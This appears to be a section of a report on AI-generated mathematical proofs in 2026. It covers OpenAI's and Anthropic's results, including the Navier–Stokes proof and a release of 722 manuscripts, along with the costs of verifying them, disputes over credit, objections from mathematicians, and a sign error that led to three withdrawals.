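In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each has 12: four lie five steps away along a row or column, and eight lie three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². With more points and a well-chosen spacing, the number of neighbours per point keeps rising, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

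OpenAI announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved this conjecture. Erdős had expected at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gave no value for δ. If δ is tiny, the new arrangements may contain more pairs than the grid only when n is enormous, but the conjecture was about growth, so any positive δ refutes it.

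In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who described the system as a reasoning model tuned to "think out loud" at great length, which gives it something like a working memory.

Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper, so this proof had nine expert readers almost from the start. At the same ratio, October's 372 result families would have needed more than 3,300 readers.

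Experts differed over how well known the problem was, which is unsurprising given how specialised mathematics is. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson called it one of the central open problems of discrete geometry. Gizmodo reported that Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard had never heard of it, though she called the proof "a beautiful application of number theory".

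By 1 August, other researchers had built on the disproof in at least five papers, which OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture was that any large set of n numbers has either nearly n² different sums or nearly n² different products. The numbers 1 to 10, for example, have 42 different products but only 19 different sums, because they are evenly spaced. Mathematicians extended the model's method to this second famous problem in about ten weeks without the programme, which could pay for more work of this kind.

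### August: ten results, and Anthropic's reply

The ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August came from an internal version of Astra, which was then its next major model. They covered far more of mathematics than the May disproof.

| Question | What the model proved |
|---|---|
| How much of a high-dimensional space can equal balls fill without overlapping? | A lower ceiling on the answer |
| How many strings of 0s and 1s can a list contain if every two differ in at least a given number of places? | An exponentially better limit |
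| Can shuffles of finite sets approximate every group (a mathematical system of symmetries)? | No, some groups are exceptions |
| For certain groups, does an associated object called a von Neumann algebra always identify the group? | No |
| How much arithmetic does it take to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant? | For an n-by-n table, a formula needs at least about n⁴/log n operations |
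| If two players who share quantum particles cannot always win a game, how fast do their chances of winning every copy fall as they play more copies at once? | Exponentially fast |
| Given a regular lattice of points and a target, how hard is it to find a lattice point close to the target? | Even fairly rough answers are hard to compute |
| How large can a convex shape be if its centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it? | The exact maximum in every dimension |
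| How many points can you join in pairs, using k colours, without making a triangle of one colour? | The number grows faster than exponentially in k |
| How many links can a network have if it must avoid certain patterns? | Answers to two of Erdős's problems |

Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that the first result improved a major limit on packing balls in high dimensions, which had not been improved since 1978. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The accompanying paper was 249 pages long.

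OpenAI estimated that finding the successful solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at its public prices. The programmer Simon Willison read the $2,000 as a limit for each problem (Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*), which would allow up to $20,000 for all ten. Even that is half the cost of one 20-person workshop at the $2,000 a head assumed earlier. Neither figure includes failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but as Harvey points out, it did not disclose how many.

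Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, soon said that Claude Fable, which was already available to the public, had reproduced roughly half of the results from OpenAI's unreleased model within 24 hours. It worked on its own from a generic prompt, without the internet. The supply of new proofs is therefore hard to limit, because outsiders with a good model and a list of open problems can produce them too.

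An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude also substantially improved a decades-old bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that after a first run failed, employees told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and to "believe in yourself". Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of a model that each work on part of a task, and produced 31 million tokens (short pieces of text). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thought this was closer to real research than solving problems that people give a model one at a time.

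### September: Fermat and Navier–Stokes

In early September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a known result whose first proof, by Wiles, had contained a gap. Nobody had previously put the whole proof into code. A swarm of AI agents wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days, according to Kakaes (2026) in *Transformation*, *Quanta*'s weekly dispatch. On 9 November Anthropic's researchers said they could now do the same job in 30 hours.

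A few days after the Fermat announcement, on 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. Friction inside the fluid evens out sharp differences in speed, but the fluid's own motion can concentrate them. If the concentrating effect is stronger, the flow may develop a singularity, where some quantity grows without limit in a finite time and the flow stops being smooth.

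*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) proves that a singularity can form in solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which settles a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof does not imply that a singularity can form in real water. Water consists of molecules, so the equations stop being accurate at very small scales.

OpenAI produced this proof very differently from the ten in August. It used 10,000 agents, which took 88 hours, according to Kakaes (2026) in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's researchers also carried key ideas from one team of agents to another. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared the role to a bumblebee moving between flowers, as Metz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to Jacobs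 (2026) in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*.

Only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved before this. Anthropic was connected to the second result too, because Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused on the problem after hearing that others were doing similar research, and a dispute over credit followed.

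### How OpenAI made and published the October release

The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof also produced the October manuscripts, but with far less help. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026), nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, rather than from a large team of agents with researchers carrying ideas between them.

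Two results did not follow this standard procedure. One is about the Riemann zeta function, and a person edited its write-up to make it easier to read. The other is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result cost $100 to $1,000. An equal split of the programme would give each result family $40,000, which is 40 to 400 times as much. That is reasonable, since a specialist's time costs much more than a model's, but it means that OpenAI could afford another release of this size far more easily than the funders could afford another programme.

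OpenAI published the manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing files and tracking changes to them. Each manuscript has its own citation details. When OpenAI corrects one, the earlier versions stay public and readers can see what changed. Fewer than half came with a complete Lean proof on release, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might have problems. By 10 October it had repaired 14 proofs in addition to the three it withdrew, according to Leech and colleagues, who regard repairs as normal in research mathematics. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

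### What the model proved

The zeta result got the most attention. The Riemann zeta function is a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how irregular the primes can be. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, so on a graph they lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is ½. Until October mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver at each edge, which gets narrower further up the strip. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript proves that none of these zeros has a real part above ⅞ or, by symmetry, below ⅛, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

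Under the new bound, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the bound on the error is around 10²¹. The Riemann hypothesis would reduce that bound to around 10¹².

Another manuscript settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The problem concerns equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The question is whether a computer could follow one general procedure to decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for solutions in whole numbers. The 62-page proof shows that none exists for fractions either.

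In theoretical computer science the biggest result was a proof of Subhash Khot's unique games conjecture. Imagine a network in which every point needs one of 100 colours, and every link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, you can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if that fails. The problem gets harder when no colouring obeys every rule. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks in which every colouring breaks nearly all of them. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

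The conjecture matters because computer scientists can use it to tell when to stop looking for better approximations. In the Max Cut problem, for example, the task is to divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the rumour of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, an expert on the conjecture at MIT, on 11 September, before anyone could read the proof. He and two other computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

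Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) lists many more results in computer science, including these:

- A program that flips coins and uses very little memory can always be replaced by one that flips none and also uses very little memory.
- Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes less than n log n time, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The logarithm now has an exponent of roughly 0.9999999999999 instead of 1, so nobody's computer will run noticeably faster.
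- Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, where the previous best method took about n^2.373.
- A quantum computer can carry out any operation on its qubits quickly if it can consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed this problem in 2007, and most experts expected the opposite answer. The proof gives no efficient way to build the table.

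### Why 722 manuscripts are not 722 solved problems

A result family contains about two manuscripts on average. Some manuscripts prove a theorem that another one needs. For example, the proof about fractions depends on two others in the release, one about elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation) and one about a link between equations and symmetric functions. The three should not be counted as separate solutions to Hilbert's problem. Anyone checking the main proof also has to check the other two, which may take different specialists.

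Not every family solves its problem. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said the 372 results either resolve an open problem or make substantial progress on one. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's figures, 63 percent of the problems were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of problems.

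| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Given to the model | About 4,000 |
| In the release | 372 |
| Fully solved | About 234 |
| Solved in special cases | About 100 |
| Other progress | About 38 |

The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it received, all of which were open research problems. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, which solve a problem by giving a case that proves a general statement false.

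The release included advances related to three of the five Millennium problems that remained unsolved, but Jacobs warns that this does not mean the model solved all three. The zeta result ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip and left open whether the remaining zeros lie on the centre line. The Hodge result covers one special family of geometric objects. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Lee, 2026) reports a significant advance on the third problem, the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns how many solutions in fractions certain cubic equations have.

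The results also vary greatly in importance. Leech and colleagues count 90 that appear on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and judge at least three worthy of a Fields Medal. AI models compiled the list, so it is a doubtful guide to what mathematicians care about, but it suggests a smaller set of results to start with. The $5 million assumed earlier for evaluation would provide about $56,000 for each of the 90 before overheads, compared with $13,400 for each of the 372.

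### Results after the programme's announcement

On 26 October, eleven days after the Simons Foundation announced the programme, OpenAI published three more results. The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. This conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture says that a region containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though the needles can overlap so heavily that the region has zero volume. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's model found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day.

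The second result was that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns puzzles that ask for a way to set n on/off switches so that a long list of conditions, each involving three switches, is met. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods reduce this to 2 raised to some fraction of n, and the hypothesis was that the fraction could never go below some positive limit, but it can be as small as anyone likes.

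Computer scientists had used the hypothesis and its stronger variants as assumptions in many other proofs, so they now have to work out what those proofs are still worth. For example, in one of the five papers that built on the unit distance disproof, Saha, Xu and Ye showed that finding the two points furthest apart in a large set takes quadratic time in certain high-dimensional spaces if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. Because the strong version implies the ordinary one, it is false too. Their theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think a faster method is impossible.

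OpenAI's third result was in physics and concerned quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together inside protons. Physicists use the theory successfully but had no proof that it exists as a consistent mathematical theory. OpenAI's manuscript is an attempt to provide one. A group of eminent physicists agreed to vet it.

By 11 November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence had also announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. Another start-up, Axiom Math, had produced Lean versions of several very large bodies of existing mathematics.

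A mathematician at Anthropic was in the news on 21 November for saying he had solved one of the most prized problems in mathematics with Claude's help (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). AI helped that month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeta function's zeros in the strip lie on the centre line, so the October bound of ⅞ for that function is out of date. The October manuscript still has some value because it also covers a large family of related functions that the Riemann hypothesis does not. But any institute that had built its application for a Math+AI grant around the ⅞ result had at most a month left to rewrite it.

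## Why did many mathematicians object to the AI companies' work?

Mathematicians were already complaining about AI companies in August, before the October release. They accused OpenAI of using other people's ideas without credit and keeping its methods secret. They also criticised AI companies in general, including Anthropic, for racing to solve famous problems and leaving everyone else to check and make sense of the proofs. OpenAI could settle the complaints about credit and secrecy by changing how it publishes. The complaint about the race is harder to settle, because a company that cited everyone properly would still solve problems faster than people could absorb the solutions.

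### The letter against the Caltech Mathathon

Students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned a "Mathathon" for 30 October 2026. In this two-day competition, participants would try to solve open research problems by prompting AI models. LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the two companies were going to sponsor it and supply $2 million in usage credits.

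In early September, critics at Caltech and elsewhere published the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which asked the organisers to suspend the event. The first four signatories were Caltech doctoral students. Peter Scholze, the Fields Medallist whose proof Lean users had confirmed in 2021, signed soon afterwards. The letter reportedly received 771 signatures. OpenAI withdrew from the Mathathon on 10 September.

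The signatories complained above all about unpaid and uncredited work. When a company announces a result, mathematicians feel obliged to verify it, explain it and sometimes refute it. The signatories expected the Mathathon to add to this work. Participants would have 40 hours, many would be undergraduates without the expertise to check the models' output, and the rules did not require them to post their results on arXiv.

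There could have been a lot of proofs to check. If each attempt cost $1,000, the top of the range that Leech and colleagues later estimated for a result in OpenAI's October release, $2 million in credits would pay for 2,000 attempts. Most attempts at open problems fail, but even a success rate of one in 20 would produce 100 new proofs in two days. The programme addresses this complaint more directly than the others because it can pay people to check proofs. But the credits for this one student event were worth 40 percent of what OpenAI later pledged to the programme.

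The signatories also worried about mathematicians who were already working on the same problems. Someone who has spent two years on a conjecture may have to drop the project when a model proves it first, even if the human approach would have taught people something different. The signatories also objected to the cost, because $20,000 in credits per person is far more than most mathematicians could spend on one result.

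Two of their points are weaker. They warned that taking part might harm students' reputations, but the harm would come from other mathematicians, who could decide not to hold it against them. The signatories also objected to a question on the Mathathon's website about what role mathematicians would have once AI could solve conjectures faster, calling its premise "empirically dubious". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution that week and its 372 result families a month later. Those results soon made the objection outdated, though they also made the complaint about unpaid checking much stronger.

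### Did OpenAI take credit for other people's ideas?

The Caltech signatories also accused AI companies of research misconduct. As evidence, they linked to Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), an August article that concerns only OpenAI and doesn't support the same charge against Anthropic.

The article is about two of the ten results OpenAI published on 1 August. One was the new limit on packing balls in high-dimensional space. OpenAI's paper presented an argument the proof depends on as new, but Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published it in 2016. Miller told Howlett that the company was overriding earlier researchers deliberately and systematically.

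The other result was that shuffles of finite sets cannot approximate every group. The key step in the proof combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had co-written. Thom praised how the model had combined them. But OpenAI's announcement had said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, and the two papers are evidence against that claim. OpenAI later corrected the wording.

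Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge group theorist who later signed the Caltech letter, took a milder view than Miller. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity for exaggerating. His account is more plausible than a deliberate plan, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training text without any record of its source, and the people who prepare the manuscript may not recognise it. The failure is still serious, because an expert on sphere packing would probably have recognised Miller's argument if OpenAI had asked one to read the paper before the announcement.

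The dispute over Navier–Stokes concerned unpublished work, which is harder to trace. Hours before OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September, Tristan Buckmaster posted a result on a closely related problem. *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Buckmaster added a statement implying that OpenAI might have based its solution on his work and might have tried to play down the part of Levent Alpöge, a colleague at Anthropic. By mid-October, The Week's *Proof* (2026) reported that both men accused OpenAI of ripping off their unpublished work.

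OpenAI had acknowledged that it turned to the problem after hearing that others were doing similar research. Knowing that experts think a problem is within reach helps a company decide where to spend millions of dollars on computing. But using that knowledge is very different from copying a proof, and OpenAI's acknowledgement does not establish that anyone copied anything. Alpöge also works for OpenAI's main competitor, so he has a commercial reason to object as well as a personal one.

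Even if OpenAI copied nothing, it beat Buckmaster to the result with computing power that no university could have afforded. This is why Cutts compares mathematics to a pay-to-win game, in which players can buy an advantage. Any company with enough computers could do the same to any mathematician.

### The Fields Medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration. Fewer than 70 people have ever won the medal. Tao (2026) gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explains that the group discussed it for about a week and did not consult more widely because the matter was urgent. The medallists invited others to sign, and more than 7,200 people had done so by 16 September.

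Terence Tao signed the declaration although he had been one of the best-known optimists about AI in mathematics. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026). Two days before the declaration, he called the video "that infamous advertisement" on his blog and complained that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI whether or not it had any value to society.

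In their declaration, the medallists object to AI companies in general using mathematical problems as a benchmark, and they do not name any company. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* (2026) presented the declaration as a protest against OpenAI, which is understandable given the timing, but Anthropic had also used its models to work on famous problems.

The medallists argue that mathematicians care about famous problems because, until recently, nobody could solve one without a new idea. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians then simplified the proof until students could learn the idea. In the medallists' view, this understanding is the goal, and solving problems is only a means to it and a proxy for it.

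An AI model can find a solution without any person gaining the insight that used to come with it. If companies compete over the number of solved problems, they produce more solutions but less of the insight that solutions used to indicate. Similarly, exam results normally show how much pupils have learned, but a school that hands out the answers in advance will raise its marks without teaching pupils anything.

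The medallists think that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. The declaration is vague about how this would happen. Most likely, people would stop working on a problem once a model had solved it, and so wouldn't develop the ideas they would have had along the way.

The Navier–Stokes proof fits this description so far. Two weeks after its release, mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford, who signed the declaration, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the 166-page paper was "not written for humans". But two weeks is a short time to study a paper of that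 length. Other researchers soon built on the ideas in the unit distance disproof, so AI-produced results can lead to new human ideas, at least when experts write a readable account of them early on.

Tim Gowers of Cambridge, also a Fields Medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) rejects the claim that understanding is the primary goal for everyone. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because they help with that. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and did not want to tell a large share of the profession, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament.

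Gowers corrects the declaration's account of mathematicians, but his correction doesn't make their situation look any better. People who mainly love solving problems lose more to AI than anyone else, because it does what they enjoy. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and he worries that the community may divide bitterly over it. He disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI and gets free and early access to its models, but has never taken money from the company. Tao also posted the essay on his own blog, which suggests that the disagreement was friendly.

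Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects much more of the argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed many times. Geometers once drew constructions, later mathematicians manipulated symbols, and some modern proofs rely on computers. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood. Nguyen therefore sees formally verified proofs by AI as another tool for mathematicians, and thinks it may be healthy for people to have to choose which proofs are worth understanding.

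Much of this accurately describes how mathematicians work, since no one checks everything they cite. But his argument relies on formal verification, which most of OpenAI's October manuscripts did not yet have. Mathematicians who cite a theorem without having read its proof also usually have colleagues who have read it and can answer questions. Nguyen accepts that it may take a "village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's output. Those mathematicians would need to be paid, and the programme is one way to do that.

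Nguyen also compares hard problems to finding longitude at sea, once a celebrated challenge but now trivial with satellite navigation. Nobody mourns the old methods. But the comparison works only for people who already agree with him that the answer is what matters, because sailors only wanted to know where they were and the medallists want to know why a theorem is true.

### Rushed releases and lost training

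The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results, which leaves no time to write a proof up properly, separate the new method from the routine steps, or cite the people whose work it builds on. The August disputes over citations are examples. According to the declaration, ideas that a model conceives never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians look after them and pass them on.

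Lior Pachter, who writes about computational biology and spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, agreed in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) that the companies rush, but also noted the irony that the medallists had rushed their own declaration. The comparison is a little unfair, because a page of opinion needs much less checking than a 166-page proof.

The last part of the argument concerns students. Supervisors often choose a problem more to develop a student's skills than to get the answer. The medallists point out that years of training used to produce both a result and a person able to ask new questions. If AI produces the result directly, there may be less reason to train students.

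Gowers gives an example of how much someone can learn from a problem they never solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, starting with whether two neighbouring cubes can differ by a cube. The first five cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The gaps between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. He found that taking gaps repeatedly eventually gives a constant for any power. This did not lead to a proof, but it helped him understand the technique much better when a teacher later introduced it.

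Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, though the young Gowers did not know that. A solved problem can therefore still train a beginner. But a doctoral thesis has to contain something new, so a doctoral student needs an open problem easy enough to solve in a few years. Such problems are probably among the easiest for AI to solve first.

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) compares the declaration to an older worry about libraries. Readers used to discover books by accident on the shelf next to the one they wanted. They valued those discoveries but gave them up for online search. If a model can produce an answer in an afternoon, mathematicians may likewise give up what they used to learn while working it out, even if they regret it.

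Pachter attacks the medallists' statement that the profession nurtures its students and ideas "with great care". He gives examples from the field behind the Navier–Stokes problem:

- Juliusz Schauder could not get a university post because of antisemitism among mathematicians. He later begged colleagues abroad for help, which many refused, and the Germans murdered him.
- Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in 1958 that the two-dimensional equations always have a unique solution. The Fields Medal committee had her on its shortlist that year but chose two men.
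- Universities told Karen Uhlenbeck that people did not hire women. In 2019 she became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, another of the highest awards in mathematics.

He adds that for 35 years Berkeley did not let Julia Robinson, whose work was central to Hilbert's tenth problem, teach mathematics. Only one of the declaration's 25 original signatories is a woman.

These cases are strong evidence against the medallists' flattering description of their profession, but they are less effective against the argument about training, since students who already get little support will not be better off if they also run out of suitable problems. A more relevant example is Berkeley's mathematics department, which lost a major NSF grant because it mentored its students poorly. If departments neglect students for reasons unrelated to AI, keeping the companies away from open problems will not fix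 it.

Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich, made a related criticism in the same Proofs and Prompts article as Nguyen. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities hire people largely on their publications. After decades of rewarding output, he writes, it would be strange to blame machines for producing it efficiently. He also found it unsurprising that companies have different goals from mathematicians, and thought that 25 Fields Medallists had wasted a chance to demand changes in how the profession rewards its members. This criticism is fair, because the declaration calls for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society without naming any steps they should take.

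Some mathematicians also feared that AI might endanger humanity's survival, a much larger concern that no grant for studying proofs could address. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about this danger on 16 September. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) argues that mathematicians have seen for themselves how fast AI is developing, so the public need not dismiss the danger as company hype.

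### The Association for Human Mathematics

Other opponents formed the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM). They announced it on 12 September but had begun work before the Navier–Stokes result. Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at MIT, told Howlett that many people had come to see the relationship between mathematics and AI companies as harmful and short-sighted.

AHM wants to protect mathematics and mathematicians from what Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) calls "the jaws of AI companies". Anyone can join for free. Members publicly commit not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text. They can also commit to avoiding AI in their core mathematical work. Working groups are drafting policies on teaching, hiring and journals.

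AHM's objections go further than the medallists'. The declaration accepts that AI could improve and speed up real mathematical study, but AHM describes AI tools themselves as a fundamental threat to mathematical understanding, because people develop expertise by writing and thinking carefully. On this view, even a free, open and honest AI system would be bad for mathematics if people let it do their thinking. AHM also objects to the AI industry's effects on society, the economy and the environment, and does not want mathematicians to be complicit in them.

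The two commitments do not clearly prevent a member from taking a grant from the programme. The Simons Foundation would pay the grantee, and a mathematician could study an AI-produced proof and publish an account of it in their own words. But a member who had also made the third commitment would have little use for credits or compute. AHM's aim of keeping mathematics independent of corporate interests would also be a reason not to take the grant at all.

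### Complaints about the October release

On 7 October, the day after OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, AHM published a statement about OpenAI alone. AHM (2026) called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI, whose advice OpenAI had cited to support the release. AHM was right that AGMAI's first request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on their internal models. *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, makes the same point.

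One sentence of the AHM statement became notorious: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician who had sent him pages of strange new formulas. Aaronson argued that anyone may try to solve an open problem, even a corporation that people hate. He added that AHM had not explained why the companies' holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and that nobody could enforce such restraint once ordinary subscribers had models this good.

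Claude quickly reproduced many of OpenAI's results in August, which supports Aaronson's point about enforcement. But he was answering the demand that companies leave open problems alone. He agreed that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better, and his blog post contains good evidence that OpenAI could have released its results in a more useful form.

That evidence comes from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof of the unique games conjecture. She told him that OpenAI's proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, though she also thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it. The proof cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. To find out what one central part of the construction was for, she had to ask Astra, which assembled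 an answer from claims scattered across the paper. If one of the people best prepared to read the proof struggled this much, the complaint about exposition is justified, and it applies to OpenAI's choices rather than to AI in general. The company could have asked an expert like her to help rewrite its most important papers before releasing them.

Others complained about secrecy. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had said almost nothing about the model's design, training or the procedure it followed. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is a step towards general intelligence or a system that works only where software can check the answers. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate. According to a rough figure that soon circulated, the model had failed on about nine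 in ten problems. Leech and colleagues contrasted this with the 45 percent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also objected that OpenAI's "reasoning traces" were only compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

A month later, on 5 November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems. The programme can do little about this because, although the Simons Foundation can pay a mathematician to work out the main idea of a proof, only OpenAI can publish what its model tried before finding the proof.

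## How can an AI-produced proof be checked and understood?

The programme's first aim is to evaluate AI-assisted results. This involves checking that a proof is correct, that it proves the theorem mathematicians had in mind, and that nobody had proved the theorem before. Anyone who wants to use the proof on other problems also has to find the idea that makes it work and explain it to colleagues. Software can do much of the checking for correctness, but the rest still depends on people who know the subject.

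### The sign error of 7 October

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the day after its October release all failed because of one sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three claimed that certain features of abelian eightfolds, a kind of high-dimensional shape, come from polynomial equations.

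Mathematicians often have to choose which of two directions counts as positive, and either choice works if they keep to it. The manuscript's convention required −1 at one point, but the model used +1. That sign went into a count whose positive and negative terms had to cancel. As a much simpler example, suppose a count has two terms, both of which should be −1. The correct total is −2, but writing the second term as +1 makes it 0.

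The manuscript then applied a theorem that requires the count to be zero. With the correct sign, the count was not zero, so the theorem did not apply and everything after that step was unsupported. The two manuscripts that relied on the construction failed too, even if all their other steps were correct.

A referee could easily miss an error like this, because a sign in a routine calculation does not look risky. To catch the error, a reader has to remember a convention the author may have chosen many pages earlier.

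Errors do the most damage in manuscripts that others rely on, so the programme could sensibly pay to check those first. Leech and colleagues point out that four other papers in the release cite the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function. That manuscript has a formal proof, but a manuscript cited as often that lacked one would be an obvious place to start.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, though not all of them had faulty proofs. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one updated citation. A spokesperson said OpenAI would try to correct errors promptly and would withdraw any paper it could not repair. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2 percent of the 722 released. The share with errors could be much higher, because OpenAI made these changes within three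 days, before anyone could have read most of the manuscripts.

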